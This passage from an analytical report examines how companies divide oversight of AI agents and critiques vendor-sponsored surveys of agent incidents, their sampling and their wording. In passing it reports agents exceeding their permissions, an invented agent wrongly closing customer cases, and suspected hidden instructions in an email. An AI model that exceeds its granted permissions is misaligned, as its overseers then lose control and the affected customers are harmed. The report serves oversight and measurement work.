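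Managers may be prompted to fix a known flaw in a mail server by a patch, a severity score and perhaps a headline, but they get no comparable prompt to review an agent's permissions. Bromiley found that the main reason for governing AI was internal risk management, at 43%, ahead of regulation at 24%, and he warns that companies can more easily put off programmes they chose to start. At the invented company, the weekly test of the agent's audit log is the sort of job that gets skipped in a month with 1,200 patches.

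The manager can partly remedy this by automating the test, so that it takes an analyst's time only when it fails. She can also ask for a rule that no department switches on another agent until someone has been named to review its alerts. The rule limits the number of agents to what the company can supervise, though it will be unpopular with departments whose agents would have caused no trouble.

### Three ways to divide responsibility

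Companies can give this work to one central team, leave it to the departments that use the agents, or split it between them. None of the surveys compares incidents or response times under these arrangements, so the arguments for each depend mainly on who has the knowledge, access and incentive to act.

In a central model, SecOps or a dedicated AI team owns every agent. The company has one inventory and one set of rules, and an analyst who gets an alert at night knows whom to call. This suits a company with a few agents that do similar work. With fifty agents in twelve departments, the central team has to learn what each one is supposed to do, and its approval queue grows. Some employees will then stop asking for approval, as executives interviewed for the AWS study described.

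In a business-owned model, the head of customer service, for example, answers for her department's agent as she would for an employee. She knows which complaints are duplicates, and her department has to deal with the agent's mistakes. But she can't read a SIEM, doesn't work overnight, and has an incentive to keep the agent running because it saves her department many hours a day. Each department head would also set separate rules. An agent that passes data between two departments might follow both sets of rules and still do something that neither head would have allowed.

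A shared model gives each task to whoever is best placed to do it, much as in the table of tasks above. It seems the best choice for most companies, because no single team has all the knowledge, but it is also the easiest to do badly. Mark Woods of Splunk warns that "When agent observability is everyone's job, it becomes nobody's job". If a policy makes SecOps and the business "jointly responsible" for alerts, each may wait for the other to act. The company can avoid this by giving each task a single named owner. Bromiley's report includes similar advice from Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, who suggests that a company name an owner, list its AI tools, write a one-page policy, brief the team and look again after 90 days.

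Naming an owner for each task doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. One of the security chiefs interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when a model makes a mistake, and pointed out that a customer whose systems are down will want someone to take responsibility. For an embedded agent, it makes sense for this to be the business owner, who chose to use the agent and can stop using it. SecOps should be responsible for the monitoring and response it was assigned, such as pausing the agent within an hour of an alert, but an analyst can't reasonably be held responsible for an agent that she had no access to and no authority to stop.

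Where possible, the budget should be divided the same way. Pogorelec reports that half of the organisations in Splunk's survey received a surprise bill this year for the data they collect to monitor their systems. If SecOps pays for an agent's logs and reviews its alerts, the department that uses the agent sees only the savings. If customer service paid for the logs and lent an employee for the 72 minutes of daily review, its head would have a reason to ask whether the agent needs to close cases at all.

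The invented company decides to share responsibility for its agents. SecOps keeps the inventory, watches for forbidden actions and may pause any agent. The head of customer service decides what her agent may do, and one of her staff checks each morning which closed cases were real duplicates. The application's administrator reviews permissions every quarter and gives the analysts an emergency account. Each of them also names a deputy to cover absences, because the agent works every night of the year.

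## What the surveys can and cannot show

The security manager at the invented company wants money to oversee more agents, and the chief executive asks how often other companies have trouble with theirs. The manager finds figures from 47% to 88%, all from surveys paid for by vendors of security or governance software.

The two highest figures come from Gravitee (2026) and AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). Gravitee sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs (APIs). Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports a lower figure. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) ran one survey for Token Security and another for Zenity, with quite different results. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is about how worried security staff are.

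| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | How the survey reached them | What it asked | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Online, through the CSA | Agent-related incidents in the past year | 65% had one | Tools to find and control agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Online, through the CSA | Security incidents involving an agent in the past year | 47% had one | Agent security |
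| Gravitee | 750 technology chiefs, engineering vice-presidents and platform heads in the US and UK, December 2025 | The research firm Opinion Matters, by job title | Agent-related incidents "experienced or suspected" in 12 months | 88% had one | Agent and API management |
| Okta | 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries, March 2026 | A panel recruited by the firm Apprize360 | AI-related security issues or close calls in 12 months (executives only) | 58% had one | Identity software, including for agents |
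| AvePoint | 750 people, managers or above, who run data, security or AI programmes | Osterman Research | Seven kinds of agent-related breach in 12 months | 88.4% had at least one | Data governance and protection |
| Darktrace | 1,540 security leaders and staff in 14 countries, October and November 2025 | Online, with the firm AimPoint Group | Concern about agents' effect on security | 92% were concerned | AI-based security monitoring |

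### Why the incident rates differ

Much of the spread in results comes from what each survey counts. On the night the invented company's agent closed 43 cases, 12 of them wrongly, nobody broke in and no data leaked, so the manager might well answer "no" to Zenity's question about security incidents. She would probably answer "yes" to Token's broader question and to Okta's, which includes close calls.

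Gravitee asked whether an organisation had "experienced or suspected an AI agent-related security or data privacy incident", according to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026). The analyst suspected hidden instructions in an email that morning, so the answer is "yes", even though she found none. AvePoint's list of breaches includes poor logging that hindered an investigation, which also happened that morning. One night's work could therefore count as an incident in four surveys but not in the fifth.

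The period a survey covers also affects its rate. Kroll (2026), a risk consultancy, reports 76%, but that figure covers two years and all kinds of AI applications and models.

Differences in wording can't explain everything, though. Okta's question covers all AI and includes close calls, yet its rate is lower than Token's. Okta surveyed executives, who may never hear about close calls that analysts handled. AvePoint's list may also have raised its rate by reminding respondents of events they had forgotten or hadn't thought of as breaches.

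The two CSA surveys are the most puzzling pair because their results differ by 18 points, even though the same organisation ran both in much the same way within a few months. With random samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6.5 points. The difference must therefore come largely from the questions, the dates or the people who chose to answer, and the published totals are not enough to separate these causes.

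Later accounts make the figures sound firmer. A month after its first announcement, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) said more than 80% of organisations in all major industries "admit to AI-related data leaks". This wording omits "suspected" and describes incidents of any kind as leaks. Claw Times, a news site, also reports the 88% as incidents that companies "experienced".

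### An incident rate with no harmless incidents

About 272 of the 418 respondents in the Token survey reported an incident. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, none of them reported "zero material business impact".

It is strange that none of the 272 incidents was harmless, because security analysts often disable an account before the intruder has taken anything. If only 1% of agent incidents were harmless, a randomly chosen 272 would have about a 6.5% chance (0.99²⁷²) of including no harmless ones. In the survey for Cequence, by contrast, more than half of the organisations whose agents had exceeded their scope described a near miss.

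It seems more likely that respondents understood "impact" loosely than that they used "incident" only for events that did damage. On a loose reading, a morning an analyst loses to 43 closed cases counts as an impact, so every incident has one by definition. If respondents did count only damaging events, the 65% would leave out near misses, and the true rate of trouble would be higher. But nearly two thirds of these organisations would then have suffered material harm from an agent within a year, when many had only just started using agents. The layout of the form could also matter, if it offered a list of harms and most people ticked the nearest one.

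The Cloud Security Alliance later wrote that every organisation with an incident "reported real business impact", which is accurate but easy to interpret in the more alarming way.

The same press release says that 65% of respondents had an incident, then gives 61% for data exposure. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* makes clear that the 61% covers only the organisations that had incidents. The share of all respondents that had data exposure is therefore about 40% (0.61 × 0.65). On the same basis, the figure for operational disruption is 28% instead of 43%, and the figure for financial loss is 23% instead of 35%.

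Other surveys sample only certain groups. Okta reports that 52% of employees have used AI tools without approval, but every worker in its sample had used AI at work in the previous three months. Including employees who never use AI would lower the figure. AvePoint's respondents all work in healthcare, finance or the public sector, so its 88.4% of "organizations" includes no manufacturers or retailers.

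### What a margin of error leaves out

In the Token survey, 82% had discovered an unknown agent. If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 418) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points either way

The true figure would then probably lie between about 78% and 86%. But the formula assumes that every organisation had the same chance of being in the sample, and people choose whether to answer an online survey about AI agents. Someone who recently found unknown agents has more reason to answer than someone who has never thought about them.

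Suppose that only 60% of all organisations had found an unknown agent, and that those organisations were three times as likely as the rest to answer the survey. The survey result would then be 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.4), or 82%. The threefold difference is hypothetical, but the result doesn't rule it out. Ten times as many respondents would shrink the margin of error to about 1.2 points but would not reduce this bias.

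A recruited panel, like Okta's, reduces self-selection because people join before they know a survey's subject. Some self-selection remains because busy security chiefs are probably less likely to join panels.

Results for small groups within a survey need even more caution. Okta compares countries and concludes that executives' confidence is better founded in France and Germany, where about a third of workers use unapproved tools. Each country supplied 10% of respondents. If the same split held among the workers, the French figure would come from about 49 people, and its margin of error would be 13 percentage points even if the sampling were random.

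Claw Times describes a VentureBeat survey of 108 companies in three monthly waves, in which the share calling auditability a top concern went from 50% to 28% to 65%. It attributes the swings to teams rushing to deploy agents and then regretting the lack of records. If each wave had 36 companies, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Chance could almost explain the fall to 28%. The rise to 65% is too large to be chance alone, but a different set of volunteers in March might explain it as well as a change of opinion would. A later VentureBeat survey, *The agent security gap*, used a single wave and sensibly drew no conclusions about monthly trends.

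### What counts as an agent

In Okta's survey, 92% of executives reported widespread or moderate use of AI agents. The question reasonably defined agents as autonomous systems that act without human intervention, but it gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples. Going by those examples, the invented company's assistant would also have counted as an agent.

A narrow definition produces a much lower number. According to Shadow AI Watch, the security company Netskope found in August 2025 that 5.5% of organisations had users running agents built with popular developer frameworks on the organisation's own premises. This figure excludes every agent embedded in a business application. The 92% and the 5.5% can both be right, but neither measures the share of companies with an embedded agent that can change records.

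The definition also affects Gravitee's best-known claim, that large firms in the US and UK run three million agents. According to CSO Online, Gravitee took the average number of agents respondents reported, 36.9, and multiplied it by about 85,250, the estimated number of businesses with at least 250 employees in the two countries, to get 3.1 million. An average like this can depend heavily on a few companies with thousands of agents, and on whether respondents count each copy of an assistant.

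In June, *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that respondents to a new Gravitee survey had 7,239,650 agents, which would be about 9,650 for each of the 750 companies surveyed. More likely, Gravitee multiplied a new average of about 85 agents per company by the same number of businesses it had used before. Gravitee also concluded that the number of agents is doubling every six months, but two surveys are weak evidence for that growth rate.

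Even the share of unmonitored agents is uncertain. Gravitee's press release gives 47%, while CSO Online gives 53%. These add up to 100%, so someone may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares. Gravitee's figures for five industries range from 42% to 50%, which fits 47% much better, unless the industries it didn't list had much higher shares. David Shipley, who heads a security-training firm, told CSO Online that he was shocked only by how low the 53% was, but he gave no count of his own.

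### Opinions in the form of measurements

Darktrace's figures show how much a result depends on which answers an author adds together. Darktrace's *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026) gives one level of concern in its title, while its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), an article on the CSA's website, gives 92%. The higher figure may include people who are only slightly concerned. When the question was about AI models from outside suppliers, Darktrace reports that 44% were "extremely or very" concerned. All of these figures measure worry, which news coverage can raise as easily as the agents themselves can.

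Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found that 97% of the enterprise leaders it surveyed expect a material security or fraud incident involving autonomous systems within 12 months. Arkose defined "material", which many surveys don't, but the answers are still forecasts, and security leaders risk little by predicting an incident that doesn't happen.

AvePoint's figure for the share of organisations' data created by generative AI, 35.5%, is an average of respondents' estimates, although the decimal point can make it look more like a measurement. Few respondents could have measured the share, since most manage at least a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data and AI-written text usually isn't marked as such.

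AvePoint also found that 17.6% of respondents didn't know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) describes these respondents as organisations "unable to determine" whether employees were doing so, but a manager who doesn't know may have a colleague in security operations who does. The increase could also mean that managers have become more honest about what they can't see.

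### How sponsors influence results

A sponsor can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing whom to ask, what to ask and which number to put in the headline. Gravitee's sample included heads of API management, the people most likely to buy its products. Its chief executive told CSO Online that the company started with the hypothesis that governance had fallen behind, and that the research "validates that". Token Security (2026) similarly wrote that its results "confirmed what we've suspected".

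In the Zenity survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and only 8% said this never happens. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which seems to count every organisation that did not answer "never".

Sponsored surveys also contain results that don't help the sponsor. Two thirds of Token's respondents reported strong visibility and clear guardrails, which gives little reason to buy Token's product. The individual answers are often more useful than the press release, and readers who compare the two can usually see where the release changed the emphasis.

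### Who is in a position to know

Okta found that 90% of executives are confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, while 52% of workers have used unapproved ones. It concludes that the executives' confidence is probably misplaced. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Okta doesn't match the workers to the executives' companies and asked workers whether they had "ever" used an unapproved tool. A company can also have visibility into tools it hasn't approved.

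Of the workers who used unapproved tools, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts. Company logs are least likely to cover those accounts, so Okta is probably right that many executives see less than they think.

The contrast is sharper for detection. In the same survey, 95% of executives were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. Among the IT and security professionals in the Zenity survey, 16% had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or none. Even if everyone in between counts as confident, the total is 56%, nearly 40 points below the executives' figure. The questions differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

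Seniority isn't the whole explanation. Security chiefs are senior too, but fewer than half of those in Okta's separate survey of security executives could confidently say where their agents are. Distance from the work may matter more. Of the executives in Okta's first survey, 91% lead or oversee teams responsible for AI, so many were also rating their own departments.

Each group knows some things well. An executive knows whether the company has a policy and a budget. An analyst knows whether the agent's log reaches the SIEM and how long the last investigation took. The sales employee who connected a meeting-notes service may be the only person who knows about it. Surveys often ask the executive all three questions. Only 8% of Darktrace's respondents were operators, analysts or incident responders, while 76% were executives, directors, managers or team leads. (The published shares add up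 to 112%, so some people presumably chose two roles.)

In AvePoint's survey, 72% of "very confident" respondents and 62% of "extremely confident" ones had an incident of unauthorised access involving AI. Because of the 72% figure, AvePoint treats confidence as a possible warning sign. But the most confident group was less likely to have had an incident, and without a rate for respondents who lacked confidence, the data can't show that confidence does harm.

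### What practitioners add

Interviews are better than surveys at showing how something goes wrong. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a SOC manager whose model mistook nightly backups for data theft. A survey would have recorded only a concern about accuracy, whereas the manager's account shows that the model lacked the backup schedule, which suggests what to fix.

Shadow AI Watch repeats a comment from Gravitee's report in which a practitioner describes colleagues using personal accounts with agents because the company was still worried about the security of AI models. Here, caution about security led employees to use agents where the security team couldn't see them. One comment can't show how common this is, but a team could check for the same thing.

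Quotations in news stories are a different kind of evidence. For *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*, Sivesind (2026) asked six experts about AvePoint's results and notes that they work for "solution providers". Their advice tends to match what their employers sell. The technology chief of SailPoint, which sells identity governance, calls permanent access "the single greatest vulnerability in the modern enterprise". The head of Acalvio, which sells decoys for catching intruders, recommends active defence inside the network. A Pathlock specialist says that non-human identities outnumber people by 20 to one, while other vendors' figures range from 80 to one to 144 to one.

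These people may well be right, and many have seen more incidents than any one company's staff. But six vendors agreeing that companies need more tools is weak evidence that they do. Readers also can't always tell from the website who is speaking. *The Hidden Risks of the Agentic Enterprise* (Peri, 2026) presents Okta's survey on the site of the non-profit CSA, though a line at the top identifies the author as an Okta executive. The article puts the 58% with an incident or close call under a heading about "Security Breaches and Data Exposure".

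An analyst describing her work to a researcher who promises anonymity has less reason to sell anything. She may still exaggerate her workload or defend her team, so it helps to ask her for a recent case and its records.

### Findings that recur

Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence when they share a design. Between August 2025 and January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance ran at least five surveys that a vendor financed and helped to write. Besides Token and Zenity, the sponsors were Aembit (*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 228 responses), Oasis (*79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI*, 383 responses) and Strata (285 responses). Some people may have answered more than one survey.

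The best-supported finding is that companies have an incomplete view of their agents, though the size of the gap is unknown. Surveys of security chiefs, IT professionals and office workers support this finding, as does ThreatDown's comparison of expected AI tools with those it found. Netskope (2026) reports that 94% of respondents have gaps in their view of AI activity. Nearly all these sponsors sell visibility tools, but AWS, which gains when companies approve agents faster, also heard from executives that slow approvals push projects out of sight.

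Unclear ownership also appears in more than one source. Splunk found it among engineers, and only 7% of organisations in Gravitee's June survey had named one person accountable for agents' behaviour. Weak preparation for stopping agents appears in both ISACA's survey and the AI Agent Index, which used product documents rather than opinions.

In Kroll's survey, 89% of organisations with very low security maturity reported an AI incident, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Mature organisations probably notice more of their incidents, which would narrow this gap, so the link between maturity and fewer incidents is more believable than most. But Kroll sells security services, and a company that has just had an incident may rate its own maturity lower.

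Several striking claims, which each come from a single sponsor, include Gravitee's agent count and doubling time, the absence of harmless incidents in the Token survey, and that survey's 21% figure for formal decommissioning. The decommissioning figure is the most plausible, but it needs a second source.

### Better ways to measure

Counting from records avoids many of these problems because nobody has to remember or guess. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) describes a study by Orca Security that used data from its own software in more than 1,200 organisations, covering AI services and agents on three large cloud platforms. However, the organisations are presumably Orca's customers, and the study would miss an agent that runs on a business application vendor's servers.

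A stronger study would repeat ThreatDown's comparison for agents, checking each company's inventory against a search of its platforms, tokens and laptops. Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose the vendors' registries list 40 agents, a token review finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The registries list two thirds of the agents that the review found, so their 40 agents are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be about 60. The two searches together found 50, so both missed about 10.

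This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that the searches are independent and that every agent could turn up in either one. The customer-records agent could never appear in a token review, so estimating the number of agents like it would require two searches that can both find them, such as a check of the vendor's console and a declaration from each department.

To measure control, researchers could time unannounced shutdowns of randomly chosen agents at many companies, with half of the tests at night. They would report the slowest times as well as the average, since one agent that nobody can stop may matter more than nine that stop in five minutes. In the Zenity survey, 58% of respondents said that detecting and responding to incidents takes five hours or longer, but those answers are recollections, whereas drills would produce times that others could check.

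Independent auditors could test the rest. They would choose agents from the applications' own consoles, not from the company's list, and ask who owns each agent and what permissions it has. They would then pick ten actions from the log and try to trace each to the request that started it. Their fee shouldn't depend on the result or come from a company that sells remedies for the problems they find. An insurer or a public body could pay for the audits and require companies to take part, so that the sample wasn't limited to companies confident enough to volunteer.
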